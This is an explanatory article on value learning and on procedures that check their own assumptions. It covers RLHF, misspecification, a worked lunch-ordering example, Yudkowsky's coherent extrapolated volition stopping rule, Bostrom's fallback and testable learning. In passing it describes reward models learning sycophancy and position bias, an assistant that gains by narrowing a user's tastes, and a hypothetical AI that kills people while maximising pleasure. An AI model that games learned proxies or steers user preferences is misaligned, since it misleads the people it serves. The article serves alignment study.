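# Value learning procedures that check their own assumptions

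## What value learning assumes about people

Value learning means inferring what a person or group values from their choices, stated preferences or feedback, so that an AI system can act on those values. Engineers use versions of it to train robots and chatbots. It is also a major topic in the theory of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Every value learning procedure relies on assumptions about the people it learns from. When one is false, the procedure can return the wrong values with no outward sign of error. Some researchers have therefore looked for procedures that check their own assumptions and stop when one fails.

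### Why infer values at all

Value learning can help when a goal is easier to recognise than to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. To write down the goal, a designer would have to build a reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation or action is, from the robot's sensor readings. Simple attempts often produce behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. Most people can recognise a properly scrambled egg, though, and a machine can learn from their judgements.

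A system could instead copy people, but one that imitates a human driver will at best drive as well as the driver. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the more demanding aim of learning what people care about and then pursuing it more capably than they can. Learned goals also carry over to new settings better than learned habits do. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, quotes two founders of the field calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But a system meant to outdo people must know which of their actions were mistakes, and the actions aren't labelled that way.

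### From behaviour to values

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal. But many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and one that gives every outcome the same reward makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among them, Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb that favours the reward function that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from its alternatives.

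Learning from comparisons requires less of people, who only have to judge which of two options is better. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. One neural network learned to assign scores that agreed with these judgments, while another learned behaviour that scored well. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers of language models later adopted the method, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The network that predicts which output people prefer is called the reward model, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) still counts reward models among the most important tools for training a language model after its initial training on raw text.

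Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that comparisons and demonstrations can both be treated as choices from a set of options. In a comparison the set is two clips, and in a demonstration it is everything the person could have done. Even switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on. The learner starts with a belief about which reward functions are plausible, works out how probable the person's choice would be under each, and shifts its belief towards the ones that make the choice likely.

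That calculation needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule that links a person's values to the choices they make. The standard one makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta \, r(c'))}$$

Here $r(c)$ is the value of option $c$, and the sum runs over all the options. The number $\beta$ (beta) measures how reliably the person picks what they value. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. If two dishes differ in value by one unit, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$.

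Choices alone do not determine $\beta$, because doubling every value and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most work assumes a value of 1 and that estimating $\beta$ requires some known reward to calibrate against. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating $\beta$ does particular harm, because the learner then treats mistakes as firm preferences. The formula also underestimates how often people err when the question is easy. With $\beta = 1$ and a gap of ten units, it predicts one error in about 22,000 choices. Human raters err more often than that, so Christiano and colleagues added a flat 10% chance that a rater answers at random. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposed varying $\beta$ between judgements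 according to how much the learner should trust each one.

All these repairs stay within the same family of models, which may not include the truth about people. Researchers call it misspecification when the true behavioural model, or the true values, lie outside what the procedure can consider. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways real raters break the pairwise version of the formula: they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and they differ from one another. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect some misspecification in practically every application, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science. Their companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), proves that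 very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, though not that it always does.

### Seven preconditions for ordering Ana's lunch

Suppose an assistant orders lunch for an office worker named Ana. It has a record of 100 past lunches, with each day's menu and what she picked. It uses the exponential model to fit a value to every dish, then orders the dish with the highest value. Ana gets the lunches she would want only if seven preconditions hold. A precondition is an assumption that must be true for the procedure to return what it is meant to.

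1. Ana has stable preferences. The assistant treats 100 lunches as 100 glimpses of one set of values, but she may still be finding out whether she likes lentils. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person of this sort, whose estimate of her own reward function approaches the truth only with experience. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a shorter-term worry, that one rater's labels drift with the rater's state during a session. Commenters on *What is ambitious value learning?* went further and suggested that someone who hears one convincing moral argument and not another may end up with different life goals.

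2. Her choices track her preferences in the assumed way. In the exponential model all of Ana's errors are noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people err systematically: they respond to framing, weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge small probabilities. The assistant also has to know what she was choosing from, which Jeon and colleagues flag as a risk whenever the option set is a guess. If the kitchen had run out of noodles by the time she ordered, her soup is no evidence against noodles.

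3. The features the assistant considers include what she cares about. It might describe each dish by name, price and calories, while Ana picks whatever won't make her sleepy before a two o'clock meeting. The assistant will then give the credit to some feature that happens to go along with staying awake. Reward models show a related fault. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), superficial features of an answer, wordiness among them, had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people.

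4. The data can single out her values. If soup always comes with fresh bread, no number of soup orders will reveal which of the two she is after. This property is called identifiability, and it can fail even when the record is endless and the behavioural model is correct.

5. Future menus resemble past ones. Values fitted to one café's dishes may be a poor guide after the office moves and the nearest kitchen is Korean.

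6. The learning process does not change or steer her preferences. Once soup arrives every day, Ana may get used to it, and her own orders on the assistant's days off will lean towards soup as well. *From intention–behavior gap to dietary affordances* describes how repeat-order buttons, search rankings and default baskets in food apps already shape habits in this way. An assistant that earned its reward by predicting her orders would even gain if her tastes narrowed.

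7. Her preferences are worth serving. Ana might knowingly and consistently prefer lunches that are ruining her health. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the usual theory of rational choice is silent on which preferences are acceptable, and they would rather align an assistant with standards suited to its role than with its user's preferences as such. Her order history cannot settle that question.

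### How the assistant learns that Ana loves soup

Suppose the café lists soup, noodles and salad in that order every day, and Ana likes noodles best. On days when she reads the menu, she follows the exponential model exactly, with $\beta = 1$, and picks noodles six times in ten and soup and salad twice each. Noodles are therefore worth 1.10 units (the natural logarithm of 3) more to her than soup or salad. But on seven days in ten she is busy and taps the first dish, soup. The figures are invented, and the table gives the expected counts, with salad's value set to zero.

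| | Soup | Noodles | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders on 70 busy days | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Orders on 30 days when she reads the menu | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| All 100 orders | 76 | 18 | 6 |
| Ana's true values | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Values the assistant learns | 2.54 | 1.10 | 0 |

The assistant sees only the totals. Its model treats the difference in value between two dishes as the logarithm of the ratio of their counts, so it puts soup 1.44 units above noodles when soup is actually 1.10 units below. From then on Ana gets soup every day. The fit can't reveal the error, because some set of values will reproduce any three counts exactly, and another 1,000 lunches would only make the assistant more confident in the wrong estimate.

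A better estimate of $\beta$ would not help either, because changing $\beta$ stretches or shrinks the gaps between dishes but never reverses their order. If the café shuffled the menu every day, Ana's hurried taps would spread evenly over the dishes. The totals would come to about 41 orders of noodles and 29 of each other dish, so noodles would lead again, though by 0.34 units instead of 1.10. Her habit would then behave like noise, which a lower $\beta$ can account for. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that a model with a learned $\beta$ can approximate many known systematic biases. That works for the shuffled menu but not for the fixed one.

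Ana is an exaggerated example of a real effect. Dayan (2011), in *Nudge to nobesity II*, moved items around on menus given to 240 students and then on the menu of a working café in Tel Aviv. An item drew about 55% of its orders when it was at either end of its category and 45% when it was in the middle. Lohmann, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Choice architecture promotes sustainable choices in online food-delivery apps*, ran a trial on a simulated app with 4,008 people, who each had a 1 in 30 chance of receiving their meal. Listing low-carbon restaurants and dishes first cut the average carbon footprint of an order by 12%. Bianchi, Luick and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of altering restaurant and menu option position on food selected*, found that listing lower-calorie restaurants and dishes first cut 209 kilocalories from an average order of 1,382, although their 9,003 participants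 neither paid for the food nor ate it.

A designer can't just subtract a standard bonus for the first item, because the direction of the effect depends on the setting. According to *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, items have an advantage at the ends of a menu, in the middle of a supermarket shelf and at the top of a ballot. People who follow the order of a list also may not be making a mistake. Lohmann and colleagues' participants were slightly more satisfied with their choices from the reordered menu.

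Language models offer close parallels. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it evaluated, with deviations of 2 to 28% depending on where an answer stood among the options. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how, if raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the learned reward can favour agreement too, so that training treats the raters' bias as a value.

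### Checks, alarms and tests

A check is a step in the procedure that looks for evidence that a precondition has failed. If it finds any, it raises an alarm, and the procedure then asks Ana, abstains from ordering, falls back on a default or shuts down. The soup case is a silent failure, in which a precondition is false but the procedure raises no alarm and returns wrong values. A false alarm occurs when the procedure stops although its preconditions hold.

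A simple check would probably catch Ana's habit. For ten days, the assistant shows her the three dishes in random order and counts how often she picks the top one. If position doesn't affect her choices, she should pick it about a third of the time, whatever her tastes. The check raises an alarm if she picks it six or more times. Ana picks the top dish on 80% of days, so she would set off the alarm 97% of the time. Someone without the habit would set it off by chance about 8% of the time. Raising the threshold to seven cuts false alarms to 2%, but the check then misses Ana 12% of the time. The formal versions of these two requirements are soundness, which limits bad output after a pass, and completeness, which limits false alarms. If Ana tapped the first item out of habit on only one day in ten, she would pass the original check 83% of the time, but this would hardly matter because the assistant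 would still rank noodles first, even on the fixed menu.

The usual way to test the finished system is to hold back some of the data, say 20 of the 100 lunches, and measure how well the assistant predicts them. It would predict soup every day and be right about three times in four. An assistant that knew the whole truth about Ana, both her habit and her preference for noodles, would make the same predictions and get the same score, so no test of predictions on the old menu can distinguish the two. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, give the general reason: machine learning is good at accuracy on signals it can observe but less useful for hidden variables. Ana's values are hidden in this sense because the data records only her orders.

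*Preference learning in shades of gray* describes better tests, benchmarks that also grade a reward model by how well a system trained on it behaves. For Ana, the equivalent would be to ask how she liked each lunch. That might well expose the error, but only after the assistant had ordered her soup for some weeks, and only if her ratings track her values, which is itself one of the preconditions. Shuffling the menu exposes the error sooner, because it changes something that should make no difference if the assumption is true, and the assistant can act on the result before it orders any lunches.

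## Early proposals to stop when human wishes do not cohere

Shuffling Ana's menu tests for one habit in one person. A system that acted for everybody would need a broader test of whether people's wishes, once corrected for mistakes, agree enough to act on. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) made the first detailed proposal for a value learner that stops when wishes do not agree enough. He wrote it at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay describes a goal for a future AI far more intelligent than people, but not how to build it.

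### From decisions to volitions

Yudkowsky's first example is Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was. Extrapolating a volition means using a model of someone's mind to work out what they would choose after corrections of this kind.

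The simplest correction is to supply missing facts. The system also asks what people would want if they thought for longer, were more like the people they wish to be, and had kept developing together. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. Examining Fred's mind shows that he actually hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that the plan would horrify him if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

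The system then extrapolates the volition of every human and acts only where many of these volitions strongly agree and no strong disagreement counters them. It weighs how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

The exponential model of Ana's lunches treats errors as noise around fixed values, whereas here the values can change on reflection. That makes the result much harder to test, because the system predicts the choices of people who know more and have thought longer than anyone alive, and no record of such choices exists.

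### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and warns that they are ad hoc and that he expects to replace them.

Spread is high when the system can't determine what a person's volition is. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one. But if you have a 30% chance of wanting one, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute, your volition has spread.

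Muddle is self-contradiction in a person's volition. For example, your volition about bananas is muddled if you would not want a banana once you had it but would complain indignantly if you didn't get one.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now, and how firm the steps towards it were. At a short distance, you would readily agree. At a medium distance, the result would seem obvious only after long education and argument. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible rather than annoying. Ana's actual decision, her hurried tap on soup, is at what Yudkowsky calls ground zero. Noodles are a short distance away, since she would agree to them as soon as she read the menu. He puts Fred's rejection of the murder at a medium distance.

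A wish can have little spread and muddle but great distance. The system might predict with certainty that people would eventually want something, and find no contradiction in that wish, even though nobody alive could understand why they would want it.

### The stopping rule

Yudkowsky calls the combination of spread and muddle "chaos". When chaos is too high, the system leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way rather than guess. If humanity's volition as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt "must fail visibly and safely". The system is testing the precondition that people's corrected wishes agree enough for it to act on them. If people just haven't made up their minds yet, Yudkowsky wants the system only to keep the options open and wait.

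He accepts imperfect prediction. In his example, the system is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposal. He thinks that might be enough to act on, but that a range from 20% to 95% would be useless. He also suggests that a planet's population may be easier to predict than one person, and that a system meant only to give emergency help needs less detail than one that makes people's decisions for them.

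Yudkowsky accepts "Humanity does not want anything coherent" as a possible answer and forbids the designers to force a different one. He allows a few retries with other plausible definitions of "want". The system could vary how far it extrapolates, try the steps in a different order, and then give up. Separately, if programmers reject an outcome, he would allow them about three attempts at a starting design, but he warns strongly against trying sixteen to find a good one.

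The small number of attempts matters because each retry gives a faulty definition another chance to pass. Suppose one faulty definition in twenty produces agreement by accident, independently of the others. Then three attempts let a faulty definition through 14% of the time, and sixteen let one through 56% of the time. A system that always ran two definitions and required both to pass would accept two faulty ones by accident only once in 400 cases. It would also stop unnecessarily more often, and it would still miss any error that both definitions shared.

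### Why "do this" needs more agreement than "do not do that"

In Yudkowsky's scheme, the system should be slow to act on people's positive wishes and quick to act on their warnings. Forbidding one narrow outcome leaves almost every other future open, so a mistaken ban usually does less harm than mistakenly steering people into a single outcome, which closes off almost all the others.

He imagines an 80% probability that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Spread and distance should weaken instructions to act much faster than they weaken prohibitions.

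The amount of agreement needed for a ban also depends on how much the ban rules out. Otherwise, a command could be reworded as a ban to require less agreement. "Do nothing except make cheesecake" is phrased as a ban, but it excludes nearly every possible future and so needs about as much agreement as a command. The rule is less convincing when the little that a ban excludes is important. Mistakenly vetoing the only cure for a disease removes very little from the range of possible futures but could kill millions.

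### An escape route inside the procedure

Yudkowsky describes a second trigger in reply to people who doubt that a machine could grasp morality. If human judgement depended on some hidden power of carbon atoms that silicon lacks, the system would detect that it could not predict human moral judgements, and the project would fail "early, visibly, and harmlessly". The precondition is that a machine can model how people judge. Researchers can partly test this by asking people about a case and comparing their answers with the system's prediction. A system that passed could still be wrong about what people would say on reflection, because the test covers only what they say now.

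The system would also stop if it could predict people very well and predicted that they would not want a machine without a soul to predict them. Yudkowsky argues that this needs no special code, because a wish to call the project off is one more wish for the system to extrapolate. He criticises designers who give an AI a few fixed moral principles and no way out if the principles are wrong, but he doesn't want to add a way out as an extra commandment either. In his design, if people's extrapolated volitions reject the scheme, the system replaces itself with something they would prefer or shuts down.

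An implicit exit like Yudkowsky's covers any objection that people would raise, including ones nobody has thought of yet, whereas an added clause covers only the failures its author foresaw. But the exit relies on the extrapolation it is supposed to check. If a fault makes the system predict that everyone approves of it, the same fault will make it predict that nobody wants it to stop. The exit therefore protects people who would reject a correct extrapolation but gives little protection against an incorrect one. An added clause that counted protests from living people would still work despite such a fault, provided the system had an incentive to obey it. The limit on chaos is closer to an added clause, since somebody has to define chaos and choose the limit.

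### What a revision two days later left standing

Part of the essay was out of date before Yudkowsky published it. In a later section he writes that he had confused a starting procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a set of rules for a world that people might like to live in. He now puts the rules on coherence and influence in the second group, and allows them in the starting procedure only if they don't make it too hard to replace. He worries that a rule requiring compromise is almost impossible to remove if people must compromise to remove it, so he thinks a sufficiently strong majority should be able to rewrite the procedure outright.

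This clearly demotes the higher bar for "do this", but it does not mention the rule against guessing. Yudkowsky repeats that rule in the answers at the end of the essay, where he accepts that enough spread could make the whole idea unworkable. The stopping rule therefore remains, but in a weaker form. Yudkowsky also used the rules on coherence to explain how agreement, opposition and strength of feeling add up, and without them it is unclear how much disagreement is too much.

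Distance is weakened more than the other measures, because it never counted towards chaos and the rule that used it to reduce the influence of remote wishes is among those Yudkowsky demoted. The remaining rules can stop the system when its answer is uncertain or contradictory, but not when the answer is merely incomprehensible. Because the first round may rewrite the procedure, later rounds have a stopping rule only if the first one keeps it.

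### Bostrom's fallback

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses Yudkowsky's proposal and an alternative he calls moral rightness in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Under this alternative, designers would build the AI to do whatever is morally right and rely on its greater intelligence to find out what that is. This approach depends on moral realism, taken here as the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks.

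*Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) quotes a condition that Bostrom adds for designers who are unsure about moral realism. If the AI puts "a sufficient probability" on there being "no suitable non-relative truths" about what is right, it should switch to coherent extrapolated volition or turn itself off. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), Olle Häggström is inclined to think that no objective morality exists, and would also accept some other default that people had judged harmless.

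Yudkowsky uses the opposite order, starting from people's wishes. He expects the extrapolation to reach any moral argument that would convince every open-minded person. Katja Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, her notes for a reading group on the book, likewise observes that an AI following people's extrapolated wishes would look into objective morality to the extent that people care about it. Starting with morality spares the designer from deciding how much human agreement is enough. But the fallback requires a new threshold for the probability that there are no moral truths, and if the AI switches to extrapolated volition, it needs the agreement threshold too.

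Bostrom's condition tests whether moral truths exist, not whether the AI can recognise them. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that even if moral values are real, what they are and how an AI would discover them remain open questions. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) considers an AI that assumes moral facts exist in a world that has none. According to that paper, the AI either never finds any facts to guide it or takes arbitrary propositions for facts. Bostrom's fallback might well work in the first case but probably not in the second. An AI that had mistaken "maximise the number of living things" for a moral truth would count its discovery as evidence that moral truths exist, which would move its estimate further from the threshold.

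Even when the check passes for good reason, the result can be fatal. In Bostrom's example, the true morality might demand the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert everything within reach into machinery for producing pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would probably die.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that human values lack justification because natural selection shaped them without tracking moral truth. They warn that an AI could change its values in response to such an argument whether or not it is sound. In Bostrom's design, a bad argument of this kind could cause a false alarm by pushing the AI over the threshold. It could also affect the fallback, because Dale and Saad note that these arguments could affect which extrapolations of people's preferences are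 coherent.

They raise a further difficulty for anyone who retreats from realism to a morality based on human attitudes. The retreat is justified only if the attitude-based view is credible in its own right, and the failure of realism does not make it so. Bostrom's trigger for the retreat is at least evidence against moral truths, not just frustration at failing to find them, but it gives no reason to act on extrapolated wishes. Shutting down avoids that problem but gives up whatever good the AI would have done.

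### Who sets the threshold

Yudkowsky does not specify how much chaos should stop the system. He wants the programmers to have no more say than anyone else, but whoever sets this limit has a great deal of say over the outcome. He accepts that 80% of humanity might form one coherent bloc and 20% another, and that the larger bloc might vote to exclude the smaller. Stopping the system whenever 15% of people firmly object would prevent this, but a 25% threshold would not. The 15% threshold would also let any firm minority of that size prevent the system from helping everyone else.

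In Bostrom's design the programmers choose the threshold and the AI supplies the estimate. Let $p$ be the AI's probability that there are no suitable moral truths. Let $g$ be what the world loses if the AI falls back although such truths exist, and $L$ what it loses if the AI presses on although they don't. Falling back has the lower expected loss when $pL > (1-p)g$, which means when

$$p > \frac{g}{g + L}$$

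The AI should fall back once $p$ exceeds 10% if continuing wrongly is nine times as bad as falling back wrongly, or once it exceeds 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad.

Both $g$ and $L$ are hard to determine. In a world without moral truths, the natural way to measure $L$ is by what people want, which is what the fallback was supposed to work out. In a world with moral truths, $g$ is a moral loss, and the designer needs a common scale to compare it with $L$. Dale and Saad list such comparisons between moral theories among the unsolved problems of acting under moral uncertainty. The estimate $p$ is also hard to check, because nobody can score an AI's past forecasts about moral realism as they can score a weather forecaster's predictions of rain.

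### Real disagreement or a faulty model

Yudkowsky's definition of spread covers variables that are random, unknown, or too hard to compute. Spread therefore reflects both facts about people and limits of the machine, and an alarm does not show which caused it.

| People's wishes on reflection | The extrapolation | Chaos | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Sound | Low | Correct pass |
| Conflict | Sound | High | Justified stop |
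| Agree | Faulty, adds noise | High | False alarm |
| Agree or conflict | Faulty, pushes everyone the same way | Low | Silent failure |

For safety, it hardly matters whether the system stops because of a real conflict or an error in its model, since it halts in both cases. But the programmer needs to know which it was before trying again. A noisy model needs to be repaired and rerun, while rerunning the system on a real conflict only risks producing agreement by chance. The programmer could investigate by giving the system more data and computing power. If the spread in its predictions keeps shrinking, the model was probably at fault. If the spread levels off, the disagreement may be real, or the model may have a limit that can't be removed. For example, Yudkowsky worries that a ban on simulating people in enough detail to make the simulations conscious could limit the accuracy of the predictions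 or bias them systematically.

The silent failure in the last row is the more serious problem. Yudkowsky remarks that someone could use the name "extrapolation" for replacing Fred with a potted plant and reading his wishes from the waving of its leaves. If this were done to everyone, with all the plants in the same breeze, the "volitions" would agree perfectly, with no spread or muddle. Distance would expose the mistake, because nobody could explain to Fred how the leaves express his wishes, but the stopping rule doesn't use distance. Catching the mistake would be left to the programmers' own tests and perhaps a "Last Judge", someone who would look at the predicted outcome before the system starts.

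Some faults could also pass a check on distance. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later account of the idea, distinguishes valid arguments from ones that merely change a person's mind, and gives the extreme example of a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain. If the extrapolation allows a trick that works on everybody, people converge. If the trick also works on people as they are today, they readily agree with the result, so the distance looks short. To exclude the trick, the system needs a standard for valid argument. In Arbital's account, that standard comes from the conditions people themselves would endorse, which the system must also infer from a model of their minds.

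## What a passed check can prove

Yudkowsky's stopping rule lets a faulty extrapolation through if the fault pushes everyone the same way, and he doesn't estimate how often that would happen. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from data, can estimate how often a check misses a fault in much simpler tasks. Researchers in the field judge a check by two properties. A check is sound if, whenever it passes, the output meets a stated standard with high probability. It is complete if, whenever the preconditions hold, it passes with high probability. Either property is easy to get alone, because a check that never passes is sound and one that always passes is complete.

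### Verifying the assumption or certifying the output

A check can be designed to show either that an assumption is true or that the output is good whether or not the assumption is true. Suppose again that Ana taps the top dish out of habit on one day in ten. The assumption that position doesn't affect her choices is then false, but the assistant still ranks noodles first. A check on the assumption would have to stop the assistant, while a check on the output could let it continue. Showing that the output is good can be far easier, because the check can ignore every failure that doesn't affect the output.

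*Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) started testable learning, a line of work on this second aim. The learner receives examples with yes-or-no labels and looks for a rule that predicts the labels of new examples. The main case is a halfspace, a rule that multiplies each of $n$ features by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. For example, a lunch app might score a dish on price, calories and spiciness to predict whether Ana will order it. An adversary may have corrupted some of the labels, so the learner only has to find a rule whose error is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the lowest error that any halfspace achieves.

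Without assumptions about the examples, every known method for this task takes time that grows exponentially with $n$. If the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution (independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1), known methods take only about $n^{1/\epsilon^2}$ time, ignoring logarithmic factors. But their guarantees don't hold if the data are not Gaussian.

### Tester-learner pairs

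Rubinfeld and Vasilyan add a tester that examines the data and outputs yes or no. Here $\hat f$ is the learner's rule, $y$ is the label of an example $x$, and opt is the lowest error of any rule in the class. The tester and learner form a tester-learner pair if they meet two conditions.

- Composability, which later papers call soundness: on any source of data for which the tester answers yes with probability at least 1/4, the learner must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, return a rule that satisfies

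$$\Pr[\hat f(x) \neq y] \le \mathrm{opt} + \epsilon$$

- Completeness: if the examples follow the assumed distribution, the tester answers yes with probability at least 3/4.

Composability implies that if the learner would fail too often on some source of data, the tester passes that source less than a quarter of the time. Running the tester 15 times on fresh data and taking the majority answer reduces that chance to less than 2%, and a source that meets the assumption then fails the test less than 2% of the time. Later definitions, such as the one in Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, combine tester and learner into one algorithm and require that the probability of it accepting and returning a bad rule is at most $\delta$.

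A pass certifies that the learned rule's error is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the best rule in the class. Suppose Ana chooses dishes that won't make her sleepy, the app records nothing related to sleepiness, and even the best halfspace is wrong about 40% of dishes. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, a pass certifies an error of at most 41%. The certificate is correct, but it doesn't protect against misspecification, because the class may contain no good rule.

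Testing the rule on held-out data doesn't replace the tester, because the rule can have the same error whether or not the assumption holds. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan imagine a learner with $\epsilon$ set to 0.01 whose rule is wrong on 25% of fresh examples. It may be that some halfspace is almost perfect and the learner missed it because the data broke the assumption, so the procedure should stop. Or the assumption may hold and every halfspace may be wrong at least 24% of the time, so the procedure should continue.

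### Why the tester doesn't have to prove that the data are Gaussian

No finite number of examples can establish that data are Gaussian. A source could pick each example at random from a fixed list of a million points drawn from a Gaussian. This source is as far from a Gaussian as possible in total variation distance, because a Gaussian has zero probability of producing any point on the list. But a tester that draws 100 examples from the list will see a repeat only about 0.5% of the time, and without a repeat the examples look just like Gaussian ones. If the tester draws more examples, the same problem arises with a longer list. For yes-or-no features, a finite number of examples is enough, but that number is impractically large. Confirming that $n$ such features are independent coin flips takes on the order of $2^{n/2}$ examples, or about $10^{15}$ for 100 features.

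The million-point source is harmless to someone who only wants a halfspace, provided $n$ is not too large. Any flat boundary through the data will have almost the same share of points on each side as it would under a true Gaussian. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, express this idea with a measure called fooling distance. For a class $\mathcal F$ of yes-or-no questions, the fooling distance between sources $P$ and $Q$ is

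$$\mathrm{dist}_{\mathcal F}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \left| \mathbf E_P[f] - \mathbf E_Q[f] \right|$$

Fooling distance is the largest difference in how often the two sources give a yes to the same question in $\mathcal F$. If $\mathcal F$ contains every possible question, fooling distance equals total variation distance, and the impossibility result applies again. For a limited class, a number of examples proportional to $d/\epsilon^2$ is enough, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. For halfspaces, $d$ is $n+1$. Bun and colleagues also prove that one can build a tester for fooling distance from any testable learner for the class. A pass therefore means, roughly, that the questions relevant to the learner get about the same answers as they would on Gaussian data, though the data may not be Gaussian.

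### Comparing moments

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester compares moments, which are averages of products of features. The average of $x_1$ has degree one, the averages of $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ have degree two, and so on. The table gives some moments of a single feature under a Gaussian and two non-Gaussian sources. One is a coin that returns 1 or −1 with equal probability. The other is a three-point source that returns 0 two-thirds of the time and $\sqrt 3$ or $-\sqrt 3$ one-sixth of the time each.

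| Average of | Gaussian | Coin | Three-point source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x^4$ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| $x^6$ | 15 | 1 | 9 |

Both sources would pass a comparison up to degree two. The coin would fail at degree four and the three-point source at degree six. For any degree, some other source matches the Gaussian up to that degree, but the higher the degree, the more values its examples must be spread over.

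The tester first checks that extreme values of each feature are rare. It then draws fresh examples, discards the extreme ones, and computes the average of every product of features up to a chosen degree. It returns no if any average differs from its Gaussian value by more than a tiny tolerance, and yes otherwise.

To show that this is enough, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that if a source has nearly Gaussian moments, then in every direction few examples lie far out, and any band of width $\epsilon$ holds at most about an $\epsilon$ fraction of the examples. A halfspace jumps from no to yes at its threshold, and a polynomial can approximate that jump well except close to the threshold and very far from it. Since few examples lie in either place, some polynomial approximates the halfspace well on the data as a whole. The learner fits polynomials, so it does almost as well as the best halfspace.

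For halfspaces and the Gaussian assumption, the tester and learner together need $n^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^4)}$ examples and about as much time, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Bun and colleagues report that later work reduced the exponent to $\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)$, which is about what the best known learner needs without a check. So the check needs few examples and little time relative to the learning, but neither is practical in this form. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's formula requires moments up to about degree 281,000.

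Adding a check can also make learning much slower. For convex sets, regions without dents or holes, a known method learns under the Gaussian assumption in time of about $n^{\sqrt n}$ for a fixed $\epsilon$. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester-learner pair for the same task needs time exponential in $n$. This rules out a general method for adding a check to an existing learner with little increase in running time.

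### Noisy labels

The moment tester checks only the examples, not their labels. In value learning the labels are people's choices, and most of the doubtful assumptions are about them. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient test of an assumption about labels. The assumption is Massart noise, under which each label is wrong with some probability below one half. That probability may differ from example to example, so the assumption would fit a rater who errs more on hard questions but is always more likely to be right than wrong.

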